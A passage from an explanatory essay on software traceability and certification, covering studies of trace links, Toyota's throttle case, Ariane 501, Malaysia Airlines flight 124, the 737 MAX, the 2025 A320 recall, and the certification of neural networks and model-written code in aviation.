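But the participants did not have to create the links. Suppose it takes an hour to record and maintain the links for one feature, and a later change to that feature takes an hour without them. A 24 percent saving is about 14 minutes per change, so the links would save more time than they took by the fifth change. This estimate leaves out the value of the additional correct solutions, which for flight software could be far greater, but it suggests why a firm with a short-lived product might not bother. The tasks were also small, and it is unclear how the result carries over to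 a million lines of code whose links may be wrong.

Rempel and Mäder's follow-up study looked at finished software. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017), a collection of short papers, summarizes it. The researchers chose 24 medium to large open-source projects. For each component, they measured how completely its links would support four development activities and compared this with the number of defects in it. Components with more complete links had fewer defects, and the relationship was statistically significant for three of the four activities.

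No rule required these projects to trace anything, so the study comes closer than most to isolating the effect of tracing. But nobody assigned the links at random. A conscientious developer probably records more links and also makes fewer mistakes, and Graydon and Holloway raise the same objection to the accident record. The study could also make tracing look less effective than it is, if projects that keep better records also trace more of their defects to the right component.

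The two studies are consistent and make up for each other's weaknesses, but neither involved certified flight software. *The Impact of Traceability on Software Maintenance and Evolution* (2021) reviewed 63 studies published since 2000. It lists many reported benefits, from analysing the effects of a change to reusing components, but concludes that the field still needs strong evidence from industry.

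### What people record when nobody checks

In 1994 Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein of Imperial College London published a study, involving more than 100 practitioners, of why traceability was still a problem despite the many tools sold for it. They found that most of the trouble was at the beginning of a requirement's life. Projects could often connect a written requirement to what came after it, but could not recover where it had come from or who had asked for it.

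An engineer working on the thrust reverser might want to know why L31 requires both landing-gear switches. The links lead up to H12 and S7, but neither contains anything about switches. The reason may have come up ten years earlier in a meeting with someone who has since retired. DO-178 also does little to capture this kind of history, apart from its treatment of derived requirements. Rushby later located most of the dangerous errors in the same early stage.

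Planning did not improve much in the next two decades. In 2013 Rempel, Mäder and a colleague reported from interviews with practitioners at 17 companies that links created without a plan often didn't suit the projects' purposes. Rempel's *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (2016) describes tracing at the time as rarely planned and often an afterthought. People make mistakes when they record links, and the links also become outdated as the software changes. Rempel built a prototype tool that could recheck a project's links after every change.

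Programmers create some links without a regulator requiring it, because their tools make it easy. When they save a change to the code, they can add the number of the bug report or feature request that prompted it. *Traceability in the Wild* (2018) examined six open-source projects and found that on average only 60 percent of changes carried such a number. The researchers trained a program to suggest the missing links. It found 96 percent of them, but only a third of its suggestions were right, so a project missing 100 links would get about 290 suggestions and have to reject almost 200. That may still be quicker than searching by hand. Researchers have since used large language models to suggest links, but a wrong link looks the same as a right one in a trace matrix, so someone still has to read both linked items.

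### Links in medical-device filings

Medical devices are a useful comparison with aviation, because US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance calls for traceability information in manufacturers' submissions, but the agency has no equivalent of the FAA's designated engineering representatives inside each firm. *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Mäder, Jones and colleagues, 2013) evaluated this information in 10 submissions and found that what regulators receive is often weak enough to cast doubt on a product instead of adding confidence in it.

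According to Rempel, every manufacturer had tried to follow the guidance, but almost all of the submissions had serious deficiencies. Some lacked whole types of link. A hypothetical example is a submission with no links between hazards and the requirements meant to prevent them. Others had individual links that were missing or duplicated. Some links were too coarse to be useful. If an infusion pump manufacturer links an overdose hazard to a 40-page requirements document, the matrix has no gap, but the reviewer has to search all 40 pages to find the requirement that limits the dose.

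Ten submissions are a small sample, and poor links don't prove that the devices were dangerous. The manufacturers may also have understood their software better than their paperwork suggested. But they had prepared these documents for a regulator, so links that nobody outside the firm will see are probably no better.

The problem extends beyond medicine. A summary from Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts computer science seminars, describes a significant gap between the traceability that guidelines for cars, aircraft, medical devices and spacecraft prescribe and what manufacturers deliver. In a related 2014 study, a team including Rempel and Mäder examined seven safety-critical systems and found none whose traceability links fully conformed to the relevant guideline.

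### Toyota's throttle

Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and no federal rule governs how they develop software. The industry has written voluntary guidelines, including the MISRA rules for C, which Lockheed Martin later used as the basis for much of its F-35 coding standard. Toyota used an electronic throttle, in which software controls how far the engine's air intake opens when the driver presses the pedal. After drivers reported cars accelerating by themselves, Toyota recalled millions of vehicles in 2009 and 2010 for floor mats that could trap the pedal and for pedals that could stick.

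The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration asked NASA to find out whether the electronics could also be to blame. NASA engineers examined the system, including more than 280,000 lines of C from a 2005 Camry, using code-checking tools, mathematical models and tests. In February 2011 they reported finding no electronic flaw that could open the throttle far enough to cause the dangerous incidents. The safety agency attributed many of the other cases to drivers pressing the wrong pedal. But NASA also warned that the system was too complex for anyone to prove that it could not be at fault, and that finding no such flaw did not clear it.

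In October 2013 a jury in Oklahoma heard a different account. A 2005 Camry had crashed in 2007, injuring its driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, an embedded software engineer, testified for the plaintiffs after he and a team had studied Toyota's source code for many months under tight secrecy. He said that a single corrupted bit in memory could stop a task that controlled the throttle and also ran many of the safety checks. The throttle could then stay open, he said, and a driver who was already braking might have to take her foot completely off the brake before another check would intervene.

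Barr also testified that NASA could have missed this because Toyota had led it to believe the main processor's memory could detect such errors, which was not true of the 2005 Camry. NASA also did not have the source code for a second chip meant to monitor the main processor.

The code was hard to follow. Barr counted more than 10,000 global variables, which any part of a program can change. If the throttle position is one of them, a reader who wants to know why it moved may have to search the entire program for instructions that could have changed it. He also found more than 80,000 violations of the MISRA rules. Most would be harmless departures from a rule, but so many make it hard to find the dangerous ones. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University testified that Toyota's design and methods fell short of accepted practice for safety-critical systems.

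The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million in compensatory damages, and the company settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. However, the plaintiffs had paid both experts, and Toyota disputed their conclusions. Nobody showed that a corrupted bit had caused this particular crash, and such a fault would leave no trace once the car restarted. The jury only had to decide what was more likely than not, and it heard about long skid marks, which suggested that Bookout had been braking.

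NASA's finding and Barr's testimony conflict less than they seem to. NASA looked for a fault that could explain the reports and didn't find one in the time it had, working partly from information that Barr said was wrong. Barr found a way the software could fail, but no proof that it had. Both needed the source code, which Toyota treated as a trade secret, and Barr's team could read it only because a court case had given them access. DO-178 would have required someone outside the programming team to compare the code with its requirements before the first car was sold, though Rushby's incidents suggest that this would not necessarily have caught the fault.

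## 1996 to 2026: failures that readable or traced software did not prevent

Toyota's code was hard to read, and no regulator had required it to be traceable to requirements. Official inquiries have also examined failures of software that was written in Ada or approved under aviation's guidelines. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were dangerous. Engineers on the Ariane 5 rocket reused requirements that had been right for an older rocket. On an Airbus A320 in 2025, the hardware apparently corrupted the software's data. The fault on a Malaysia Airlines flight in 2005 is harder to classify.

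### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, broke up 39 seconds after its main engine ignited. DO-178 did not apply to rockets, but the programme kept thorough records, which the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) praises for their "completeness and traceability".

The rocket measured its own movement with two identical inertial reference systems, one in use and one on standby. Their software was almost the same as on Ariane 4, and the part that failed was in Ada. In simplified form, the fatal instruction looked like this:

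```
Reading := Integer_16 (Horizontal_Bias);
```

`Horizontal_Bias` was a number related to the rocket's sideways speed, and `Integer_16` can hold nothing above 32,767. A larger value raises an exception. Programmers can prevent this by checking first:

```
if Horizontal_Bias > 32_767.0 then
   Reading := 32_767;
else
   Reading := Integer_16 (Horizontal_Bias);
end if;
```

The engineers had found seven variables that might cause such an error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent, and because they reasoned that these values were physically limited or had a wide safety margin. That was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but sideways speed built up five times as fast on Ariane 5.

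The software detected the error, because the conversion raised an exception. But the specification required the computer to shut down after any exception. That rule was meant for random hardware faults, where the standby unit can take over. The standby unit was running the same program on the same data and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had never happened.

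The calculation aligned the sensors before lift-off and had no purpose in flight. On Ariane 4, it kept running for 50 seconds after the system entered flight mode so that the crew could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 4 used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets' software would stay the same.

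A trace matrix would probably not have exposed the function, because it traced to a genuine requirement. That requirement was more than ten years old, and a reviewer would have had to ask whether it still applied. Tests written from the requirements could not help either. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification, so a tester working from it had no reason to try Ariane 5's speeds. The Board found that ground tests with simulated flight data would have revealed the fault. The project had planned to include the real units in its full-flight simulations, but dropped the idea in 1992.

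SPARK might have done somewhat better, because its proof tool would have flagged the conversion as unproven until somebody stated a limit for the horizontal bias. But engineers who believed that Ariane 4's limit was enough would probably have stated that limit, and the proof would have succeeded.

The reason for leaving the three variables unprotected was somewhere in the project's documents instead of the source code, and outside reviewers were unlikely to find it there. The Board recommended giving such justifications the same attention as code, and asking reviewers to judge the substance of an argument instead of checking that somebody had done a verification. Most of its advice concerned the assumptions behind the traceability links, which the programme had got wrong despite its excellent records.

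### Malaysia Airlines flight 124

On 1 August 2005 a Boeing 777 was climbing out of Perth when its displays showed it flying too fast and too slowly at the same time. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, and its airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The captain disconnected the autopilot and returned to Perth.

ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), the Australian investigators' report, traces the upset to a unit that measured the aircraft's movement with six accelerometers. The sequence took four years:

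1. In June 2001 accelerometer 5 failed. Most failed accelerometers give a reading of zero, but this one gave high values. The software stopped using it.
2. Somebody switched the aircraft's power off and on again, as happens routinely. The software restarted without checking the maintenance memory, which recorded that accelerometer 5 had failed.
3. In August 2005 accelerometer 6 failed. The software excluded it and went back to using accelerometer 5.

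The manufacturer had developed the software under DO-178A, with some changes from the forthcoming DO-178B. The manufacturer tested every feature of the navigation software against its requirements, but no test combined a high failed reading, a restart and a second failure. The error was in every version, but in an early one, numbered -03, other functions happened to suppress its effect. In 1998 the manufacturer revised those functions to make the unit easier to repair, which exposed the error again.

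Whether flight 124 fits Rushby's view that bad requirements cause such failures depends on what the requirements specified about restarts. If they required the software to ignore a failed sensor permanently, the programmers made a mistake. If they didn't cover restarts, the code may have matched them exactly. The ATSB calls the fault an error in the algorithm, but also notes that testing was limited to the original specification.

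The unit's fault tolerance also hid the first failure. Because it could work without one accelerometer, it only logged a maintenance message, and the airline did not have to replace the unit. *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, a 2007 paper by Chris Johnson and NASA's Michael Holloway, discusses this aspect of the case.

Another leftover function made the upset less severe. The flight computer compared the unit's figures with those from a backup and used a middle value. Boeing's engineers had added this function to guard against bad data, and they kept it even after analysis and tests led them to conclude that such data could not occur. A rule that removes all code without a current requirement would have removed this function, which helped to protect the 777's passengers, as well as the one that destroyed the Ariane 5 rocket.

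Four weeks after the incident, the FAA ordered airlines to load version -03, which still contained the error but suppressed its effect. The manufacturer removed the error in version -08, which airlines could install from that November.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and its nose tended to rise when the angle of attack (the angle between the wings and the oncoming air) was already high. Boeing added a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS contributed to the crashes of a Lion Air 737 MAX in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX in March 2019, which killed 346 people in total.

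Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. It could move the tail by 0.6 degrees, and it needed signs of both a high angle of attack and a hard turn. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees and relied on one angle-of-attack sensor. A much simplified version of the low-speed logic might be:

```
if Angle_Of_Attack > Limit and Flaps_Up and not Autopilot_On then
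   Trim_Nose_Down;
end if;
```

Suppose a low-level requirement specifies the same logic in English. The code complies with it and passes four tests, which are enough for MC/DC. The trace runs from the system requirement to the object code without a gap. If the sensor reads 20 degrees too high, the program pushes the nose down on a healthy aircraft, as required. Checking the code against the requirement would find nothing wrong at any software level, because the dangerous mistake is in what `Angle_Of_Attack` is allowed to depend on.

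That decision was part of the safety analysis, which comes before DO-178. According to Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash, Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major" in normal flight, the category that corresponds to Level C. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and counter the problem within seconds. It did not allow for repeated activations, although MCAS could activate again after the pilots had corrected it. The Lion Air crew corrected it more than twenty times before they lost control. The "major" rating also meant that Boeing did not have to do the more rigorous analysis that might have shown what a single bad sensor could do.

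The FAA asked an international panel, with members from NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to review the approval. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes MCAS as having evolved "from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system", and gives poor communication as a possible reason why nobody dealt with the consequences of this change. AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function.

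Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA did much of the checking. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports the panel's findings that the FAA's "limited involvement" and inadequate awareness of MCAS kept it from judging Boeing's proposals properly, and that some of these employees had faced "undue pressures". The Seattle Times had reported that the safety analysis Boeing gave the FAA still listed the 0.6-degree limit. Boeing replied that the FAA had considered the final configuration. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

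If the newspaper was right, a well-kept traceability link might have helped, because someone who changed 0.6 to 2.5 could have followed it to the safety analysis and seen that the hazard rating depended on the old figure. Under DO-178, developers send derived requirements back to the safety engineers for this reason. But someone still had to recognise that the larger movement made the old rating doubtful, and the FAA could only check that judgement if it knew about the change.

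The FAA's rules for changed aircraft made this less likely, because they let a manufacturer reassess only the parts it has changed and the areas those changes affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had followed these rules, which worked for separate changes but did not account for how several of them combined. It also warned that compliance with every regulation "does not necessarily ensure safety".

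Boeing began its fix by changing the requirements. The revised MCAS compares readings from two sensors, activates only once per event, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the controls.

### The 2020 law

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020 as part of a spending bill. It changed who had to tell the FAA what, and who could check it:

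- Manufacturers of airliners must tell the FAA about any system that can operate safety-critical controls without a command from the pilots, including how it can fail.
- The FAA approves the individual employees who act for it inside companies, and assigns them advisers from its own staff. Managers who interfere with them can face civil penalties.
- The FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical design features.
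- The FAA has to revise its rules for changed aircraft so that engineers assess each change in the context of the whole aircraft.

The law did not change DO-178, which seems right, since nobody had shown that the MCAS code failed to meet its requirements. Disclosure is probably the most useful change, because the FAA can't question a hazard rating for a function it doesn't understand. The law's effect is harder to judge. An expert panel set up by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated staff had reduced interference but still allowed opportunities for retaliation. The law also required modern crew-alerting systems on aircraft approved after December 2022, but Congress exempted the remaining 737 MAX models just as the deadline arrived.

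### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the drop after four or five seconds. NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial site that reproduces the US accident investigators' records, gives an altitude loss of about 100 feet and 22 minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

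Attention turned to the elevator and aileron computer (ELAC), which converts commands from the pilots or the autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A particle can flip one binary digit in a computer's memory, so that a stored 2 (00000010) becomes 130 (10000010). The source code is still correct and traceable to its requirements, but the computer is using a number that no instruction produced.

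Software can defend against flipped digits, for example by comparing several copies of a value, or by ignoring a reading that doesn't repeat, as the thrust reverser software did in the earlier example. The problem affected the ELAC B computer when it ran software version L104. According to AeroMorning, it did not affect the same computer with earlier software, or a newer model. EASA (2026) describes the weakness as a "susceptibility introduced by a software update". The directives don't explain what in the update caused it. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one engineer suggested that a condition in the new code might be more exposed to flipped digits than its predecessors, but only as a theoretical possibility.

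The fault was in the hardware, but its effect depended on the software. Testers could have checked the software against a requirement to withstand corrupted data. Without one, the new version could have met every requirement and still been more vulnerable than the old version.

EASA issued its emergency directive on the day of Airbus's announcement, and the FAA issued a matching one. Airlines had to replace or modify each affected computer before the aircraft flew again, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) puts the number of aircraft at about 6,000. Airlines fixed most of them by returning to the previous software version, L103+. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) reports that this took a few hours at most and could be done between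 flights, but that some older aircraft needed new hardware. Within days, Airbus said the work was nearly complete.

Configuration records seem to have made this possible, though no official has said so. These records show which version of each program and part is on which aircraft, and are separate from the links between requirements and code. DO-178 requires developers to identify and archive versions at every level from A to D, so L103+ was a known, approved product and nobody had to rebuild it. The directives also depended on records that airlines already kept. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July, identifies the bad and good computers by part number and divides the fleet by each aircraft's configuration on 29 November.

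The records were useful but not perfect. Castanet's *Airlines adopt software fix for Airbus A320* reports that American Airlines identified about 340 of its 480 aircraft as affected and expected the true number to be lower. Airbus revised its instructions twice by the following day, partly to clarify which aircraft configurations they covered. Many of the computers could accept new software through a data connection, which also helped. An airline could have used its records to find the aircraft whose computers could not, but it would still have needed replacement units.

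The cause of the incident is still uncertain, despite the speed of the recall. The US National Transportation Safety Board, whose inquiry was still open in August 2026, mentions only a "concern with ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor", from a preliminary assessment by Airbus. A notice from the French investigators, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, suggests that the nose dropped while one ELAC was handing control to another, but it only summarizes early information from the United States. Three passengers have sued JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's maker, Thales. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that their lawyers use the French notice to question the radiation explanation. The radiation and handover explanations could both be true, since a corrupted value might have triggered the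 handover.

Airlines that go back to an old version lose whatever the update was meant to improve, but some accept that loss without being ordered to. *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) reports that American carriers have avoided updates to the aircraft's flight management software because of numerous bugs. One of these bugs drew the FAA's attention in the autumn of 2026. *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency cleared it on the grounds that pilots remain in control when it occurs.

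## 2016 to 2026: machine learning meets the traceability rule

Investigators of the Ariane 5 and Malaysia Airlines failures could eventually find the instructions that had gone wrong and the decisions behind them. A trained neural network contains no such instructions. It multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called weights, and adds up the results, layer after layer. Developers run a training program that adjusts the weights on many examples until the outputs are close enough to the right answers, so nobody chooses the individual weights.

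The code that runs the finished network is short and easy to read. One layer might look like this in Ada:

```
for N in Neurons loop
   Sum := Bias (N);
   for I in Inputs'Range loop
      Sum := Sum + Weight (N, I) * Inputs (I);
   end loop;
   if Sum > 0.0 then Output (N) := Sum; else Output (N) := 0.0; end if;
end loop;
```

The outer loop computes one neuron at a time, and `Bias` holds one more trained number for each neuron. A low-level requirement for this code might be "multiply each input by its weight, add the products and the bias, and replace a negative total with zero", and every line would trace to it. But the same lines could run a network that spots runways or one that predicts fuel use. The program's behavior depends on the numbers in `Weight` and `Bias`, which the requirement doesn't specify.

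DO-178C does cover files of settings, which developers have to check against the requirements that define their contents. In the thrust reverser example, the 3 in the file traces to a requirement for three identical switch readings. For a network, somebody would have to write hundreds of thousands of requirements like "weight 412,007 is 0.0183". The trace would be complete, but a reviewer would learn nothing from it, because the only reason for 0.0183 is that training produced it.

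The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes the same break in traceability. Designers normally derive each level of requirements from the one above and can explain how the lower level covers the higher one. With a trained network, the FAA writes, "those links are broken". Engineers can still trace the code to the definition of the network, but they cannot trace that definition to the reason for it.

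Coverage measurement fails too. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test can achieve 100 percent coverage of a network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. The only decision in the Ada code is whether `Sum` is positive, and in a layer of 50 neurons a single input will usually make some sums positive and others negative, which satisfies even MC/DC. Unwanted behaviour in a network also has no separate line of code, like the stray `Workshop_Mode` line, that the tests could fail to reach.

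### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS Xu is the drone version of a family of collision-avoidance systems. It outputs either "clear of conflict" or an instruction to turn left or right, gently or sharply. It chooses based on seven quantities, including the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and the speeds of both aircraft.

The original design was a table. Its designers computed a score for each of the five possible advisories at millions of combinations of the seven quantities, and the drone would look up its situation and take the advisory with the best score. Stanford's Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, with Michael Owen of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, tried replacing the table with a network. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the sizes:

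| Form | Numbers stored | Storage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full table | About 108 billion | Hundreds of gigabytes |
| Reduced table | 600 million | Over 2 gigabytes |
| One large network | About 600,000 | 2.4 megabytes |
| 45 small networks | About 11,000 each | About the same in total |

The figure of 108 billion follows from their statement that the reduced table is 180 times smaller. Even that table was too big for existing certified avionics, which they thought could handle anything under 120 megabytes. Modern hardware could have held it, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. Using the network instead avoided the need for new hardware but created a different certification problem, which nobody yet knew how to solve.

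They also tried a decision tree, a chain of simple comparisons that a person can follow step by step. At sizes up to 100 megabytes, it gave a different advisory from the table in over 6 percent of cases. The large network differed in 2 percent of cases, or about 2.4 million of the table's 120 million situations.

Some of those differences were improvements. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had about 18 percent fewer near mid-air collisions than the table, probably because it varies smoothly between the table's points. But it took 50 times as long to run, so Julian and colleagues divided the situations into 45 groups and trained a small network for each. The first set of small networks ran fast enough, but had 25 percent more near mid-air collisions than an updated table.

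Julian and colleagues found one cause in the table. Its designers had added a penalty to the "clear of conflict" score when two aircraft were due to pass within 4,000 feet of each other, which stopped the system from ending an alert too early. The penalty created a sudden jump in the scores that the networks reproduced badly. The team removed it from the training data and applied it to the networks' output with a few ordinary equations. After this and one other change to the training, the networks had 1,451 near mid-air collisions per 10 million encounters, against 1,472 for the table. They reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did.

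Only the penalty would have been easy to handle under DO-178C. Once it was a separate calculation, a reviewer could trace it to a requirement and test it at 4,000 feet, but the rest of the behaviour remained in the weights.

### What a proof covers

Ten million simulated encounters are still only a sample, as Julian and colleagues acknowledge. They suggested also using Reluplex, a program that tries to prove statements about a network for every possible input. A network of two neurons is enough to show the idea. Suppose it receives the distance to another aircraft in thousands of feet, and the system gives the advice with the higher score:

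```
Clear_Score = max (0, Distance - 2)
Turn_Score  = max (0, 6 - Distance)
```

The tool must prove that the system never reports "clear" within 3,000 feet. Each `max` either gives zero or passes its sum through, so the tool can treat the cases separately. Below 2,000 feet, the clear score is zero and the turn score is at least 4. Between 2,000 and 3,000 feet, the clear score is at most 1 and the turn score is at least 3. The turn score is higher in both cases, which together cover every distance within 3,000 feet, including those nobody tested. If the requirement had been 5,000 feet, the tool would have returned a counterexample such as 4,500 feet, where the scores are 2.5 for clear and 1.5 for turn.

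Each neuron doubles the number of possible cases. *MUC-G4* (2025) describes the ACAS Xu networks that researchers use to test such tools. Each network has 300 hidden neurons, which makes about 10⁹⁰ cases. Reluplex avoids most of them by ruling out impossible ones early. When its developers ran it on ACAS Xu networks in 2017, it proved several statements of this kind, found inputs that violated others, and ran out of time on some.

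A proof shows only that the network meets the requirement as written. If 3,000 feet is too close, the network can satisfy the requirement and still let two aircraft collide. A handful of proofs also doesn't show whether most advisories are correct, or which of the 2.4 million differences from the table were mistakes. The proofs apply to the network as a set of equations, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that moving a network from the machines that trained it to a small aircraft computer can change its results slightly, so somebody has to check the installed version as well.

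ACAS Xu is also an unusually easy case, because its inputs are physical quantities with known limits and its table supplies answers for comparison. By contrast, nobody can express "this image contains a runway" as limits on the brightness of each pixel. Engineers can try to prove something weaker, that small changes to a particular input don't change the output. *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports tests of this kind on ACAS Xu, which cover only the neighbourhood of the chosen inputs.

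### Learning assurance

The European regulator's approach, which it calls learning assurance, is to check the process that produced the weights instead of the weights themselves. According to the definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, developers must show that they found and corrected errors in the learning process, that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, and that it performs well enough on new or disturbed inputs.

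The idea grew out of joint work with the firm Daedalean on a network that finds runways. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) sets out the process as a W. Conventional aircraft development has a V shape, with requirements going down one side and tests coming back up the other, and learning assurance adds a second V for data and training. An invented runway detector shows what the records might contain:

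| Record | Content | Traces up to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System requirement | Show the pilots where the runway is during an approach | |
| Operating conditions | Daylight; visibility above 5 km; paved runways 30 to 60 metres wide | System requirement |
| Data requirement | At least 100 images for every combination of sun angle, surface, width, weather, distance and slope | Operating conditions |
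| Data | Image set 7, with the source and label of each image | Data requirement |
| Trained model | Version 12, with the training settings and the program that produced it | Image set 7 |
| Behaviour test | Mark the runway's corners correctly on images that the training program never used | System requirement and operating conditions |

If each of the six factors has five bands, there are 15,625 combinations and the team needs almost 1.6 million images. A reviewer can still check the records for missing combinations, such as wet runways at sunset in image set 7, much as they would check a trace matrix for a requirement with no test.

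DO-178 avoids the problem of statistical testing by relying on checks of code against requirements. With a neural network most of those checks disappear, so the safety argument depends more on tests and the problem returns. The limit at Level C is one failure in 100,000 flight hours. If the detector is at that level and the aircraft makes one approach an hour, the team would need about 300,000 approaches without a dangerous error, by the rule of thumb from Rushby's example. Thousands of images from one approach would count as little more than one image, because they are nearly identical.

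### Where the rules stand

No regulator had a finished general rule for airborne machine learning by early October 2026. The main documents are:

| Document | Scope | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | AI that assists people or works with them | Guidance, March 2024 |
| EASA rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 | The same two groups | Published November 2025, still a proposal in September 2026 |
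| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Adds advanced automation and more kinds of AI | Published June 2026; comments closed 12 August |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Supervised learning, finished before use, up to Level C | Draft in its latest public account |
| FAA roadmap | Principles, research and planned guidance | First version, 2024; not a means of compliance |

Manufacturers can use the concept papers to prepare, and EASA can use them to set conditions for individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would at first accept only networks trained on labelled examples, with training finished before use, and would accept none at Levels A or B. A team also can't justify a lower level by arguing that the network is a small part of a larger system.

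EASA wrote the 2025 proposal in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal was planned for 2026 (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025) and would apply the general framework to the rules for each branch of aviation (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) lists its recent work but doesn't mention a second proposal.

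The industry standard has a double name because SAE International and EUROCAE are writing it together, as RTCA and EUROCAE did with DO-178. Their committee started in 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft, reports that a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. The slides gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* gave the end of December. No published version had been found by early October. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee had not agreed on initial guidance for Levels A and B.

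The FAA has taken part in that work but, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, is concerned that the draft puts more emphasis on how developers produce a network than on the network they install. Critics have made much the same complaint about DO-178. The FAA wants applicants to state and demonstrate properties of the finished network, such as its expected error, how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

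Meanwhile the FAA works case by case. Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots. Collins described the network's operating conditions, training data and test results, and agreed with the FAA on a means of compliance. The software is at Level D, which doesn't require links from requirements to source code, so the broken links matter less at this level than at higher ones. Cofer, who with his co-authors describes the project as a useful pathfinder, works for Collins.

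### What the new records leave out

These records show how a team produced a network, but not why it gives a particular output. If the runway detector marks a motorway as a runway, an engineer can identify the model version and every image in its training set, but not which weights caused the error or which training images produced those weights.

The effects of changing a neural network are also harder to predict. Julian and colleagues removed small batches of connections from their large network, retraining it each time, and found that the changes in its advisories were "sporadic and global". A team that retrains a network therefore has little reason to trust any of the old test results, whereas after correcting a conventional program it repeats the tests linked to the code it changed.

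The team also cannot show that a network does only what somebody asked for. NASA and the FAA call this property innocuity, and the FAA calls it the largest challenge for AI. For example, the detector may have learned to rely on the white lights beside most runways in its training images, and fail at an airport with different lights. The requirements don't cover the lights, and the dependence doesn't show up as an unexecuted line of code. Testers will find it only if they happen to try an airport with different lights.

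The links at the top are also weak. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA offers only limited guidance on deriving a network's operating conditions from those of the whole system, and on keeping the two traceable to each other. If everyone overlooks an operating condition, it will be missing from the data requirements, the images and the tests, so checking these records against one another will not reveal the omission.

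*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a personal essay on the June 2026 concept paper, reports that EASA calls the declared operating conditions a "proxy" for traceability. The word is fair because the conditions let a reviewer check whether the network was working within the limits its developers had tested, while a conventional trace also lets the reviewer check which requirement an action served.

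### When a language model writes the code

A language model that writes Ada or C for an aircraft poses a different problem, because its output is ordinary source code and the model itself is not installed on the aircraft. Engineers can read the code, link it to requirements and measure its test coverage. The FAA states in its roadmap that companies are responsible for their products and for showing compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created". It also planned to ask applicants to disclose such use of AI early.

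The model might produce this code for L31, which requires `Deploy` to be true if both wheels are on the ground and the lever is pulled, and otherwise false:

```
if Left_On_Ground and Right_On_Ground and Lever_Aft then
   Deploy := True;
elsif not Lever_Aft then
   Deploy := False;
end if;
```

The code is readable but wrong. If the aircraft bounces back into the air with the lever still pulled, neither branch runs and `Deploy` stays true. The four tests from the earlier example all pass and achieve full MC/DC if the tester resets `Deploy` to false before each one. Someone has to compare the code with L31 and notice that "otherwise" is missing. A human programmer could make the same mistake, but if a model writes code much faster than people do, reviewers have far more code to compare with the requirements, and DO-178C doesn't reduce that work.

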